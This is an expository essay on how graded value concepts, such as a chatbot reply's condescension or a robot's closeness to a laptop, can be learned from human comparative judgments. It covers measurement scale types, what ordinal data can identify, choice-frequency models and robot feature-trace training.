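# Learning graded value concepts from human judgments of more and less

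## Graded concepts, ordinal judgments and types of scale

A graded concept is a property that comes in degrees, such as the condescension of a chatbot's reply, the intrusiveness of a robot's movements near a person, or the seriousness of a crime. Designers often want a machine to respond to the degree of such a property and not just its presence. For example, a chatbot might rewrite a draft that is very condescending but leave alone one that is only slightly condescending. To do this, the machine needs a number for each case, and that number has to come, directly or indirectly, from people.

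People are not good at rating directly how much of a concept something has. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, wanted to teach robots properties such as closeness to a laptop. They decided against asking users to put a number on each situation, because users would have to give too many numbers and the numbers would be too noisy. Künstle (2024), in *Machine Learning for Psychophysical Scaling with Ordinal Comparisons*, reviews older experiments in which training, instructions and the choice of examples all shifted people's direct ratings. A rater might score a reply 6 out of 10 for condescension in the morning, and 4 after reading several much more condescending replies. The same rater will usually have little trouble saying which of two replies is more condescending. This is an ordinal judgment, which states that one item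 (a reply, a text, a robot position) has more of the concept than another but not how much more.

The evidence for comparisons over ratings is good, though not unanimous. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, cite several studies in which human comparisons of texts gave more robust rankings than direct ratings did, and one study with contrary evidence, by Wood and colleagues (2018). Yes-or-no labels also avoid numbers, but they discard differences of degree, which may reduce accuracy even when the final decision is yes or no. Mason and Kurtz, in *Improving Category Learning through Graded Classification*, had 111 students learn to sort hexagons of varying size and brightness into two categories. Students who also heard how good an example each hexagon was reached 91% accuracy by the end of training, against 83% for those who heard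 only "correct" or "incorrect".

### The concept as a function

Mathematically, a graded concept is a function *c* that gives each item *x* a scale value *c*(*x*), a number representing how much of the concept the item has. Item *x* has more of the concept than item *y* exactly when *c*(*x*) > *c*(*y*). Bobu and colleagues use this form for robots. Their function takes the state of the robot's arm and its surroundings and returns a number that is high when the concept is strongly present and close to zero when it is absent.

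For a finite set of items, such a function exists if the judgments cover every pair, with ties allowed, and are transitive, so that if D has at least as much as C, and C at least as much as B, then D has at least as much as B. Each item's rank can then serve as its scale value. The gaps between the numbers are meaningful only under stronger conditions. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, complains that psychometrics, the field that builds psychological tests and scales, accepts without serious testing the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities. The same complaint applies to condescension. It is fair to infer from how people talk about replies that they can be ordered by condescension, but the claim that one step in the order is twice as large as another is a further hypothesis that needs its own support.

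It also matters whose concept the function represents. In an early study of this kind, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone asked 266 students which crime was more serious in each of 171 pairs, drawn from a list of 19. He stated explicitly that he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, whatever the actual consequences of the crimes, and he allowed that the students might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The same restriction suits condescension, so a reply's "true" scale value is its value under the concept as some group of people uses it.

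A user's spreadsheet formula returns an error, and five chatbot replies, A to E, all correctly point to the same missing bracket. Reply A does only that. B adds that this is an easy one, C begins by explaining what a bracket is, D congratulates the user on trying, and E suggests asking someone good with computers next time. Suppose their true levels of condescension are 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5, in that order. The zero and the unit are conventions, but the order of the replies and the relative sizes of the gaps between their levels count as facts about them.

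Real raters compare two replies and pick one without seeing these numbers, and the analyst sees only their picks. If we assume the values in advance, we can check how much of them a given method recovers.

### Scales and their permitted transformations

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed a way to resolve a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured, which had occupied a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science for seven years. Stevens, a psychologist, defined measurement broadly as any assignment of numerals to things by a rule. Different rules give different types of scale, and each type has its own permitted transformations, which are changes to the numbers that leave the scale as good as before. How much information the numbers carry depends on which transformations are permitted.

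On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so they can be transformed by any strictly increasing function. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the harder of two minerals scratches the softer. *An introduction to Psychometric Theory* (Revelle, 2025) compares ranks on the Mohs hardness scale with readings from a sclerometer, which measures scratch hardness. Talc and gypsum, ranked 1 and 2, have readings of 0.59 and 0.61, while corundum and diamond, ranked 9 and 10, have readings of 949 and 85,300. The minerals in each pair are one rank apart, so the ranks don't show that the second difference in hardness is far larger.

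An interval scale also lets one compare differences. Its permitted transformations have the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, so both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

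Ratio scales, such as length, have a fixed zero. We can change the unit only by multiplying every value by a positive constant, as when converting feet to inches, so "twice as long" stays true in any unit.

The table gives the assumed values of the five replies, then a version of those values that an interval scale permits, then one that only an ordinal scale permits.

| Reply | Assumed value *x* | 2*x* + 10 | *x*² |
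|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 11 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| E | 3.5 | 17 | 12.25 |

All three columns put the replies in the same order. In the assumed values, the gap from A to D (2) is larger than the gap from D to E (1.5), and it is still larger after doubling and adding ten (4 against 3). Squaring reverses this, making the gaps 4 and 8.25. Stevens offers squaring or cubing as a test. If the numbers still serve their purpose afterwards, the scale is not even an interval scale.

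### What each use requires

Whether losing the gaps matters depends on how the designer uses the numbers. Ranking needs only the order, so a chatbot that writes several drafts and sends the least condescending one will send the same draft whichever column it uses.

To set a cut-off, a designer needs the order of the replies and one point placed in that order. If the designer wants to hold back every reply more condescending than C, then C is that point, and D and E lie above it in every column. A bare number such as 1.5 separates C from D in the assumed values, but all five replies exceed it in the middle column, so the chatbot would send none of them. Scores learned from comparisons carry this risk. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in the most common model, adding a constant to every score changes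 none of the predicted choices, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading such a score as an absolute measurement.

Weighing one concept against another requires at least an interval scale for each. Robot designers have traditionally used a weighted sum of features, and a chatbot designer might score replies by helpfulness minus condescension. Suppose reply C has a helpfulness of 3 and reply D has 4.5, measured on a separate interval scale. With the assumed condescension values, C scores 3 − 1 = 2 and D scores 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so D scores half a point higher. With the values in the middle column, the designer has to halve the weight on condescension because the unit is half as large. D still leads by half a point (−2.5 against −3), since the added ten lowers both scores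 equally. With the squared values and the original weight, C scores 2 and D only 0.5, so C now scores higher even though the judgments of which reply is more condescending are the same.

A smaller weight would fix the result for this pair, but not the scale as a whole. The steps from A to C and from C to D are equal in the assumed values but become 1 and 3 after squaring, and no single weight can make them equal again. If only the order is known, the trade-off between condescension and helpfulness therefore depends partly on whoever chose the numbers.

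Averages have the same problem, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one chatbot produces replies A, C and E, and another produces C, D and D. The second is more condescending on average with the assumed values (1.67 against 1.5), but the first is with the squared values (4.42 against 3). The median avoids this problem because it is reply C for the first chatbot and reply D for the second in every column. Stevens held that, strictly, means should not be used with ordinal scales, but he did not want to ban them because they often lead to fruitful results in practice. Instead, he advised caution about the conclusions. That advice seems right for a rough comparison of two chatbots, but it is less reassuring when a machine optimises the average.

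A target such as "half as condescending as last year's model" requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no condescension, and comparisons between replies do not provide such a scale.

### More of the concept, more of an attribute, and better

None of this helps if raters answer different questions. Thurstone's first requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* is to specify what raters should compare. This is difficult for value-laden concepts because "more" can refer to several things at once.

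Directness illustrates the difficulty, since a reply can have too little or too much of it. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the plan runs out of money in its fourth month. An evasive reply says that every plan has areas to explore. A plain reply says that the money runs out and shows the calculation. A harsh reply calls the plan hopeless. Ranked from least to most of the underlying attribute, directness, the replies are evasive, plain and harsh. But the designer may care instead about how well a reply's directness suits the occasion. Most raters would presumably rank the plain reply highest on that, and they might well disagree about the other two. If raters are asked which reply is better, they also have to consider everything else about the replies. Even a rater who dislikes harshness could prefer the harsh reply if the plain one had a mistake in its calculation.

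No permitted transformation of an ordinal scale can turn one of these orders into another, because it keeps the plain reply between the other two, whereas a scale of suitable directness has to put it on top. Tversky makes the same distinction in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (1992), a memoir of the psychologist. It is natural to assume that everyone wants more money and less pain, but people tend to prefer intermediate levels of temperature or risk, and they differ on which level they prefer.

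Condescension is easier, because less of it is nearly always better, other things equal. When other things are not equal, the better reply may not be the less condescending one. If reply A had pointed to the wrong bracket, many raters would call E the better reply, and an analyst who took "better" to mean "less condescending" would put E, the rudest of the five, at the polite end of the scale. Naming the property in the question avoids this error. For one of the data sets that Licht and colleagues use, workers judged which of two campaign advertisements was more negative towards the candidates it mentioned, not which was the better advertisement.

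### Where the methods come from

The methods for turning such judgments into scales are about a century old. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, published in 1927, treats the share of people who pick one item over another as evidence of the distance between the two. A year later, Ernst Zermelo worked out a closely related model for chess tournaments. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names the model now bears, rediscovered it independently in 1952. Coombs thought that Thurstone's approach rested on strong assumptions that mostly could not be checked, so he started from order alone. His unfolding technique, published in 1950, deals with attributes of which each person has a favourite amount. The Bradley-Terry model became the standard one in machine learning. Chatbot developers collect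 judgments of which of two responses is better, fit a reward model that gives the preferred responses higher scores, and then train the chatbot to score well; *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in production that learns in this way. Licht and colleagues applied the same training objective to the kind of question Thurstone studied, fitting small models to human judgments of which text had more of a named property, such as fear of immigration. With as few as 1,000 compared pairs, these models could match or beat much larger language models that were only given a prompt.

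## What orderings alone can and cannot identify

Suppose raters compare the five chatbot replies in every possible pair and never make a mistake. Their ten answers put the replies in the order A, B, C, D, E, from least to most condescending. The assumed values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5 reproduce all ten answers. So do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000.

Judgments of more and less can identify a scale only up to a strictly increasing transformation, no matter how carefully they are collected. Let *c* be any scale that reproduces the judgments, so that *c*(*x*) > *c*(*y*) exactly when raters judge that *x* has more of the concept than *y*. If *f* is any strictly increasing function, then *f*(*c*(*x*)) > *f*(*c*(*y*)) exactly when *c*(*x*) > *c*(*y*), so the transformed scale reproduces every judgment too. Conversely, if two scales both reproduce the judgments, then pairing each item's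 value on one with its value on the other gives a strictly increasing function between them.

In statistics, data identify a quantity if only one value is consistent with both the data and the stated assumptions. A noise-free order identifies a scale only up to an increasing transformation, and adding more replies doesn't change this. A new reply that falls between D and E shows that there is a gap between them but not how large it is, and the same proof holds for infinitely many replies.

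### When a comparison of means survives

Squaring the condescension values reversed which of two chatbots had the higher average, and a smaller example shows how this can happen. Group X has two replies, both with the value 2, and group Y has two replies with the values 1 and 2.5. X has the higher mean, 2 against 1.75, but after cubing every value, Y has the higher mean, 8.31 against 8.

Orderings alone can settle some comparisons of means. Suppose groups X and Y are the same size and each is sorted from lowest to highest. If X is at least as high as Y at every rank, and higher at one or more, then X has the higher mean under every strictly increasing transformation. This is true of replies B, D and E compared with A, C and D. If Y is higher at even one rank, an analyst can make Y's mean higher by choosing a transformation that stretches the scale enough between the two values at that rank.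 In the example, Y is higher at the top rank, and cubing stretches the top of the scale.

*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends comparing medians instead, which resist such reversals as long as each median is the value of an actual item. X and Y have only two replies each, so the usual rule of averaging the middle two values would give their means again. A median also measures something different from a mean, since a chatbot that insults one user in ten can have the same median as one that insults nobody.

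### The dispute over happiness scales

The best-known use of the increasing-transformation argument concerns surveys of happiness. The American General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and economists have long coded the answers as numbers and compared groups by their means. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) asked when such answers identify which of two groups is happier on average. With three answers and no assumption about how happiness is distributed, one group can be ranked above another only under strict conditions. Nobody in the happier group may give the lowest answer, nobody in the other group may give the highest, and the share of the happier group giving the highest answer must be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. The last condition is needed because the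 happier group's middle answers might all come from people at the bottom of that category and the other group's from people at the top. None of the groups that Bond and Lang compared in their data analysis, published as an appendix of the same title (Bond and Lang, 2018), met these conditions.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed within each group. Bond and Lang show that even then, the ranking of the means holds on every scale only if the groups have exactly the same variance. Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If we replace each person's happiness *h* with e^*h*, an increasing transformation, a group's mean becomes e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are its old mean and standard deviation. The new means are 4.48 for the first group and 4.57 for the second,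 so the ranking reverses.

Using transformations of this family, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. They argue that the distributions needed for these reversals are no stranger than those of familiar economic quantities, and compare their skewness to that of American income and wealth.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that most of these reversals need implausible scales. Relabelling the answers can reverse the direction of an effect only if the effect runs in opposite directions in different parts of the happiness distribution. They illustrate this with the Easterlin paradox, the finding that a country's people do not become happier on average as it grows richer. In the American data, the share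 of "very happy" people fell as income per head rose, but so did the share of "not too happy" people. Coding the answers 1, 2 and 3 gives a small fall in mean happiness because the first share fell by more. To cancel this fall, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" has to be 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Beyond that ratio the effect turns positive, but it never reaches statistical significance, even if the upper step shrinks to nothing. (Bond and Lang did obtain a significant reversal, because their method also lets happiness vary with income inside each answer category.)

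Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unevenly people space the answers on a life satisfaction scale. British and American respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then used sliders to place the eleven numbers along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant. The 883 people who passed the checks averaged 0.17 on an index that runs from 0 for equal gaps to 1 for a scale with a single jump. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimated effects changed sign under some increasing transformation of the scale, and about 25% did so under a transformation with a plausible degree of unevenness.

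Kaiser and Lepinteur find this fairly reassuring about the direction of effects, though one in four results is a lot to lose. They are less optimistic about ratios of effects. Estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment varied substantially even with mildly uneven spacing. A designer who weighs condescension against helpfulness needs this kind of ratio.

This defence also depends on the numbered answers, each of which gives some information about gaps if the person treats the numbers from 0 to 10 as evenly spaced. A rater who picks D over C as the more condescending reply doesn't indicate how far apart the two are. Bond and Lang's argument therefore applies in full to scales built from comparisons alone, and information about the gaps has to come from another source.

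### Ordering distances instead of items

A researcher can instead ask whether reply D is closer in condescension to A or to E. D is closer to E under the assumed values but closer to A under the squared ones. Both sets of values put the replies in the same order, but one answer about distance can distinguish them. The rater still gives no numbers and only compares two distances.

If the same researcher asks whether B is closer to A or to C, an ideal rater will call it a tie, because B lies halfway between them. C also lies halfway between A and D, and D lies halfway between B and E. These three ties identify all the gaps. If A is at 0 and B is at 1, C must be at 2, D at 4 and E at 7, which are the assumed values in a unit half as large.

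Most real sets of items contain no exact ties, and many studies force raters to choose. In this example, a forced choice would make raters answer the three tied questions at random. If the analyst discards those answers and holds the positions of the other replies fixed, B can be placed anywhere between A and C without contradicting the remaining answers.

Distance is also the same in both directions, so questions about closeness can't show which end of the scale is the condescending one. One ordinary comparison, such as asking whether A or E is more condescending, is enough to determine that.

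Finding positions for items that match an order of distances is called ordinal embedding. Its main theorems concern what happens as the number of items grows. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) considers items in a bounded, connected region of space and assumes that raters have correctly answered every question of the form "is *x* closer to *y* or to *z*?" As the items fill the region, every arrangement that agrees with the answers approaches the true one, apart from a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a change of overall size. Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved this a year earlier for richer data, in which raters can compare the distance between any two items with the distance between any other two. For a single concept, the region is a stretch of a line, so rotation doesn't arise. Once an ordinary comparison has fixed the direction, only the zero and the unit remain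 arbitrary, as on an interval scale.

Repeated halving shows why the order of distances is enough. Le Gouic (2019), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, starts from two items and looks for the item midway between them. The midpoint is equally far from both, and every other item is at least that far from one of them. Both properties depend only on the order of distances, so any other arrangement with the same order must put the same item in the middle. The same argument applies to each half, then to each quarter and so on, until every item's position relative to the two ends is fixed.

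Le Gouic adds the assumption that every pair of items has a midpoint at exactly half the distance between them. This excludes cases where the order of the distances is right but the distances don't add up. Suppose that the distance a rater perceives is the square root of the difference in scale values. The square root is an increasing function, so the rater still orders all distances the same way. But an interval of length 4 has a perceived length of 2, while its two halves have a perceived length of 1.41 each, or 2.83 together. For condescension, the assumption means that the steps from A to B and from B to C together make up the step from A to C. That seems reasonable to demand of a scale, but the order of the distances can't establish it.

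*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) extends the theorems to items on a sphere. It also covers the kind of data used in unfolding models, in which people rank items by closeness to their own favourite position.

### How much error remains on a line

A theorem about infinitely many items is little comfort to someone with fifty replies. For items on a line, Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, give an explicit bound. Rescale the true positions so that the lowest item is at 0 and the highest at 1. Let α be a distance such that every point between 0 and 1 has an item within α of it. Take any other set of positions that agrees with all the answers about which of two items is closer to a third. After a suitable shift, rescaling and, if necessary, reflection, each of these positions differs from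 the true one by less than

2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2).

The proof is another halving argument. The first item to the right of the centre is closer to 1 than to 0, so its counterpart in any matching arrangement must also lie in the upper half. The gaps between items are at most 2α, so this item is at most 2α beyond the centre. The same reasoning applies to the quarters and the eighths. Each round of halving adds at most 2α to the possible error, and after about log₂(1/α) rounds the pieces are as small as α, so further halving does not help.

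With about 50 items spread roughly evenly, α is about 0.01 and the bound is 0.16, or 16% of the range. With about 500 items, the bound falls to 2.3%. The five replies leave a gap between D and E that covers 43% of the range, so α is about 0.21 and the bound is larger than 1, too large to provide any guarantee.

Complete data of this kind are also hard to collect. There are about 62,000 possible questions for 51 items and about 62 million for 501, although many of the answers follow from others.

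The bound describes the worst case. Ellenberg and Jain show that it can't improve much in general, because in some sets of items, none lies exactly midway between two others. Every answer then has some slack, and items can move by nearly α without changing any answer. But large errors require the items to move in a coordinated way. If each item moves at random within a distance of more than 1/*n* of the range, where *n* is the number of items, the chance that all the answers stay the same shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

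A large gap in the data is a more serious problem. Ellenberg and Jain place half the items close to 0 and the other half close to 1, then move the second group a thousand units further away. Every answer about which items are closer stays the same, because each item is still closer to its own cluster than to the other, and the order of distances across the gap does not change. A designer who collects neutral replies and openly insulting ones, with nothing in between, will have the same problem. The designer will need intermediate replies to learn how far apart the two groups are, because no question about closeness among the existing replies can show it.

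### What choice frequencies add

So far we have assumed that raters make no mistakes. Real raters disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, and their inconsistency is useful. If everyone judges E more condescending than A, but only 62% judge B more condescending than A, it is natural to infer that E is further from A than B is.

To make that inference precise, let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that a rater picks *x* over *y* as having more of the concept. Assume that

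*P*(*x*, *y*) = *F*(*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)),

where *F* is a strictly increasing curve, the same for every pair. This curve from differences to probabilities is the link function. Because it is increasing, a larger probability always means a larger difference, even if nobody knows the curve's shape. Suppose raters pick D over A in 88% of comparisons and E over D in 82%. Then the gap from A to D is larger than the gap from D to E, as in the assumed values, and the squared values are out. Ordinary comparisons have now produced an order of differences without anyone asking about distance.

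Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gave conditions under which such a scale exists. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states them as two conditions. One is the quadruple condition, which requires that *P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *P*(*a*′, *b*′) exactly when *P*(*a*, *a*′) ≥ *P*(*b*, *b*′). For example, if raters pick E over D more often than C over A, they must also pick E over C more often than D over A. This follows from arithmetic when the frequencies increase with differences in scale value. If E − D is larger than C − A, then adding D − C to both sides makes E − C larger than D − A. Real frequencies can violate the condition, so an analyst can test it.

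Debreu's other condition, solvability, requires a rich set of items. If raters pick E over A 97% of the time and E over D 82% of the time, then for every percentage in between, the set must include an item that raters pick E over exactly that often. Five replies can't satisfy this condition, but a robot's distance from a person comes closer to satisfying it, because a researcher can vary the distance as finely as needed.

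With a set this rich, halving works again. The researcher looks for an item M that raters pick over A exactly as often as they pick E over M. The two differences are then equal, so M is halfway between A and E, whatever the shape of the curve. Repeating this gives as many equal steps as the researcher wants. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) shows that a continuous scale of this kind, on a set of items without breaks, is unique except for its zero and unit. Once the researcher has the scale, plotting the choice frequencies against differences on it gives the curve as well.

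Judgment frequencies can show how far apart items are only if raters are inconsistent. If raters never made a mistake, every frequency would be 0 or 1 and would give only the order of the items. For the same reason, a pair on which everyone agrees gives at best a lower limit on the difference between its items. Estimating differences across the whole scale therefore requires a chain of items from one end to the other, each close enough to the next that raters sometimes confuse them.

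With only a few items, frequencies still order the differences in value but leave a range of possible sizes for each one. Analysts usually narrow this range by assuming a particular curve. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on what response times reveal about preferences, notes that the popular probit and logit models are special cases of Debreu's form. Probit uses the cumulative normal curve, as Thurstone did, and logit uses the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The assumed curve gives each difference a definite size based on its frequency, so with few items, some of the information about size comes from the curve rather than the raters.

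One curve may not fit every pair. Ryan points out that people rarely choose an option that is transparently worse than the alternative, even though models of this type predict frequent mistakes whenever the difference is small. Something similar could happen with replies A and B, which are identical except that B adds a remark that the problem is easy. Raters who see them side by side may notice the remark at once, and nearly all of them might then pick B as more condescending, although the assumed gap is only 0.5. An analyst who took this near-unanimity as evidence of a large gap would place B much too high. Replies that are worded differently throughout are harder to compare, so the same gap would produce more disagreement.

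### Whether equally noticeable differences are equal amounts

Even if a single curve fits all pairs perfectly, reading the result as amounts of the concept requires a further assumption, that two differences are equal if raters notice them equally often. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* separates intensity of preference from ease of comparison, using the first to order pairs and the second to order choices. Its theory then requires a single function that represents both orderings. The assumption that the two coincide is a substantive hypothesis about raters.

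Choice frequencies give the wrong spacing between items if larger amounts are harder to tell apart. Suppose four items contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of a concept, and a rater's impressions of them vary from moment to moment, independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of half the item's amount. For the items at 1 and 2, the impressions differ by 1 on average, and their standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 combine to 1.12, so the rater picks the larger item about 81% of the time. For the items at 4 and 8, the average difference is 4 and the combined standard deviation is 4.47. The ratio is the same, so the rater again picks the larger item about 81% of the time, as also happens with the items at 2 and 4. A scale based on these frequencies would therefore space the four items equally, for instance at 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the gaps in amount are 1, 2 and 4.

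More data from the same raters would not expose the error. In this example every frequency depends only on the ratio of two amounts, and so on the difference of their logarithms. The logarithmic scale therefore satisfies the quadruple condition exactly, and a dense set of items would identify it as an interval scale, even though it isn't a scale of amount. A group with the amounts 1 and 8 has a higher mean than a group with 4 and 4 (4.5 against 4), but the recovered scale, which fits every frequency, again reverses the order of the means (1.5 against 2).

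An analyst can check for this problem by asking raters about distances. If raters go by amounts, they should judge the item at 4 closer to the item at 2 than to the item at 8, while on the recovered scale it is halfway between them. A clear majority for "closer to 2" would count against equating how noticeable a difference is with how large it is. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence in favor of equating them, because raters might also judge distances by ratios. For some attributes, though not for condescension, an outside measurement is available. Kaiser and Lepinteur had respondents rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then report it in ordinary units, which shows how evenly they used the numbers.

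One could instead define equal steps in condescension as equally noticeable ones. The assumption then becomes a convention, which is useful for some purposes. A designer who wants to predict how many users will notice that one draft is more condescending than another needs such a scale. But equally noticeable steps need not be equally harmful, and a chatbot that trades condescension against helpfulness needs a scale whose steps are closer to equal in harm.

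Economists have argued for decades about whether choices can reveal more than the order of someone's preferences, and many hold that they cannot. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine the philosopher Patrick Suppes's work on the question and cautiously defend the possibility. Caution seems right for condescension too. Choice frequencies support an interval scale of how easily raters tell replies apart, but separate evidence is needed to interpret that scale as measuring amounts of condescension.

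The table lists what each kind of data identifies if the assumption beside it holds.

| Data | What the data identify | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free comparisons of every pair of items | The order of the items | The judgments are transitive |
| Answers on a numbered scale | Approximately an interval scale | People space the numbers about evenly and use them alike |
| All answers about which of two items is closer to a third, for a few items | The order of the items up to reversal, and limits on the gaps | Distances add up along a single line |
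| The same answers, for items that fill the range | Positions up to shift, reflection and unit | Distances add up along a single line |
| Choice frequencies for a few items, with an unknown curve | The order of the items and of the differences between them | One strictly increasing curve holds for every pair |
| Choice frequencies for a dense set of items, with an unknown curve | An interval scale, and the curve itself | One strictly increasing curve holds for every pair, and the items leave no breaks |
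| Choice frequencies for a few items, with an assumed curve | An interval scale | The assumed curve is correct, and chains of comparisons link all the items |
| Choice frequencies read as amounts of the concept | The relative sizes of gaps in amount | The conditions for an interval scale hold, and equally often noticed differences are equal amounts |

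## Teaching a concept with ordered traces

Comparing items in pairs is slow, and a robot arm can take far more positions than anyone could compare that way. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed collecting many comparisons in a single movement. A person places the arm where a property is strongest and guides it steadily to where the property is absent, while software records the arm's states. To teach a robot to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, for instance, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. In the recorded sequence, called a feature trace, each state should have at least as much of the property as every state after it.

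Replies can also form a trace. If someone sorts the five chatbot replies from most to least condescending as E, D, C, B, A, the result is a trace of five states, which contains ten comparisons. A network trained on traces outputs numbers with definite gaps between them. Any increasing transformation of the scale would preserve the order, so something besides the order must determine the size of those gaps.

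### From a movement to a loss

Bobu and colleagues described the full method in a longer 2022 article. They pair every state in a trace with every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in their experiments, yields 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the function *c* from these pairs. The function scores each state, usually from the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects.

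Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the data. For two states *s* and *s*′, let *d* = *c*(*s*) − *c*(*s*′). The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that *s* has more of the property as

*P*(*s*, *s*′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

The ordering loss adds up −log *P* over all the ordered pairs, with the earlier state as *s*:

*L*_order = Σ log(1 + e^(−*d*)).

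A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to this loss. A pair whose scores differ by 2 adds 0.13 if the order is right and 2.13 if it is wrong.

Because this loss compares states only within a trace, one trace could run from 8 down to 5 and another from 3 down to 1. Bobu and colleagues assume that every trace starts at the property's highest value and ends at its lowest, unless the person indicates otherwise. They therefore pair the start of each trace with every other start, and each end with every other end, and add a second loss for these pairs:

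*L*_equal = Σ [log(1 + e^(−*d*)) + log(1 + e^*d*)].

This is smallest when the two scores are equal. Each pair then adds 1.39, compared with 2.25 if the scores differ by 2.

The total loss is the weighted sum *L* = *L*_order + *λL*_equal. Ten traces of 31 states each contain 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equated ones (45 pairs of starts and 45 of ends). Bobu and colleagues set *λ* to 10 and entered each equated pair five times to keep the ordered pairs from dominating the loss.

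The last step is normalization. After each pass through the data, the method rescales the network's output using its smallest and largest values on the training data, so that the property runs from 0 to 1. This is meant to make the weights of different properties comparable in the robot's objective. It also makes the unit depend on which states the traces include. For example, D would score 1 if it were the most condescending reply in the training data, but its correct score would be 0.57 if the data also included E.

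### Percentages for starts and ends

Some properties have no steady path from their highest value to their lowest. Suppose a robot should avoid passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, avoid passing between them. To teach it about the gap, the person has to start some traces there, where the property is already weaker than above the objects. Bobu and colleagues let the person label the start of such a trace with a percentage of the property's full range, and also label the end of a trace that stops above the minimum. The defaults are 100% for the start and 0% for the end. Of the six properties they tested, only this one needed other values.

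The training procedure uses the percentages in *L*_equal. Let *R* be the gap between the network's highest and lowest scores, and let *v* be the percentage written as a fraction. Before comparing a labelled start with the other starts, the procedure adds (1 − *v*)*R* to the labelled start's score. If the scores span 4 units and the person labels a start 50%, the loss is smallest when that start scores 2 units below the highest score. For a labelled end, the procedure subtracts *vR* from the score.

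These labels are direct numerical judgments, which feature traces were designed to avoid, but each trace needs at most two of them, and the person can refer to examples of 0% and 100%. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that such reference points help. People scored robots either on the percentage of a task completed or on a general scale from 0 to 100. When a robot making tea dropped the cup onto the table but still finished, the percentages had an average standard deviation of 16.1 points between people, compared with 22.5 for the general scores. Giving percentages took no detectable extra effort. However, a spread of 16 points is still wide when judging whether a state is halfway along a scale.

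### How well the method works

Bobu and colleagues tested six properties on a real arm with seven joints:

- the height of the robot's hand above a table
- how far a coffee cup was from upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that had moved since training
- closeness to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than to the side
- closeness to two objects or the space between them

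Someone familiar with the algorithm gave 20 traces for each property except the moved laptop and the two objects, which got 40 each. The researchers then trained networks on random subsets of the traces and compared their scores with those from a known formula on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for good results on table height and the laptop. The property with two objects was the hardest, and the network learned only its general shape.

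Twelve volunteers with technical backgrounds then practised on one of the properties and taught three others by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Networks trained on their traces made much smaller errors than an untrained network, and these errors did not differ significantly from those of networks trained on expert traces (*p* = 0.096). But with only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Bobu and colleagues expect novices to do somewhat worse than experts.

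A trace teaches a robot to recognize a property, but not whether the property is good or how much it matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes traces as supplementary feedback, which must be combined with another form. For that other form, Bobu and colleagues used corrections, in which a person pushes the arm off its planned path, or demonstrations of the whole task. They compared the results with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from demonstrations alone. Before measuring errors, they rescaled every learned objective to run from 0 to 1, because changing an objective's zero point or unit would not change the robot's best behaviour.

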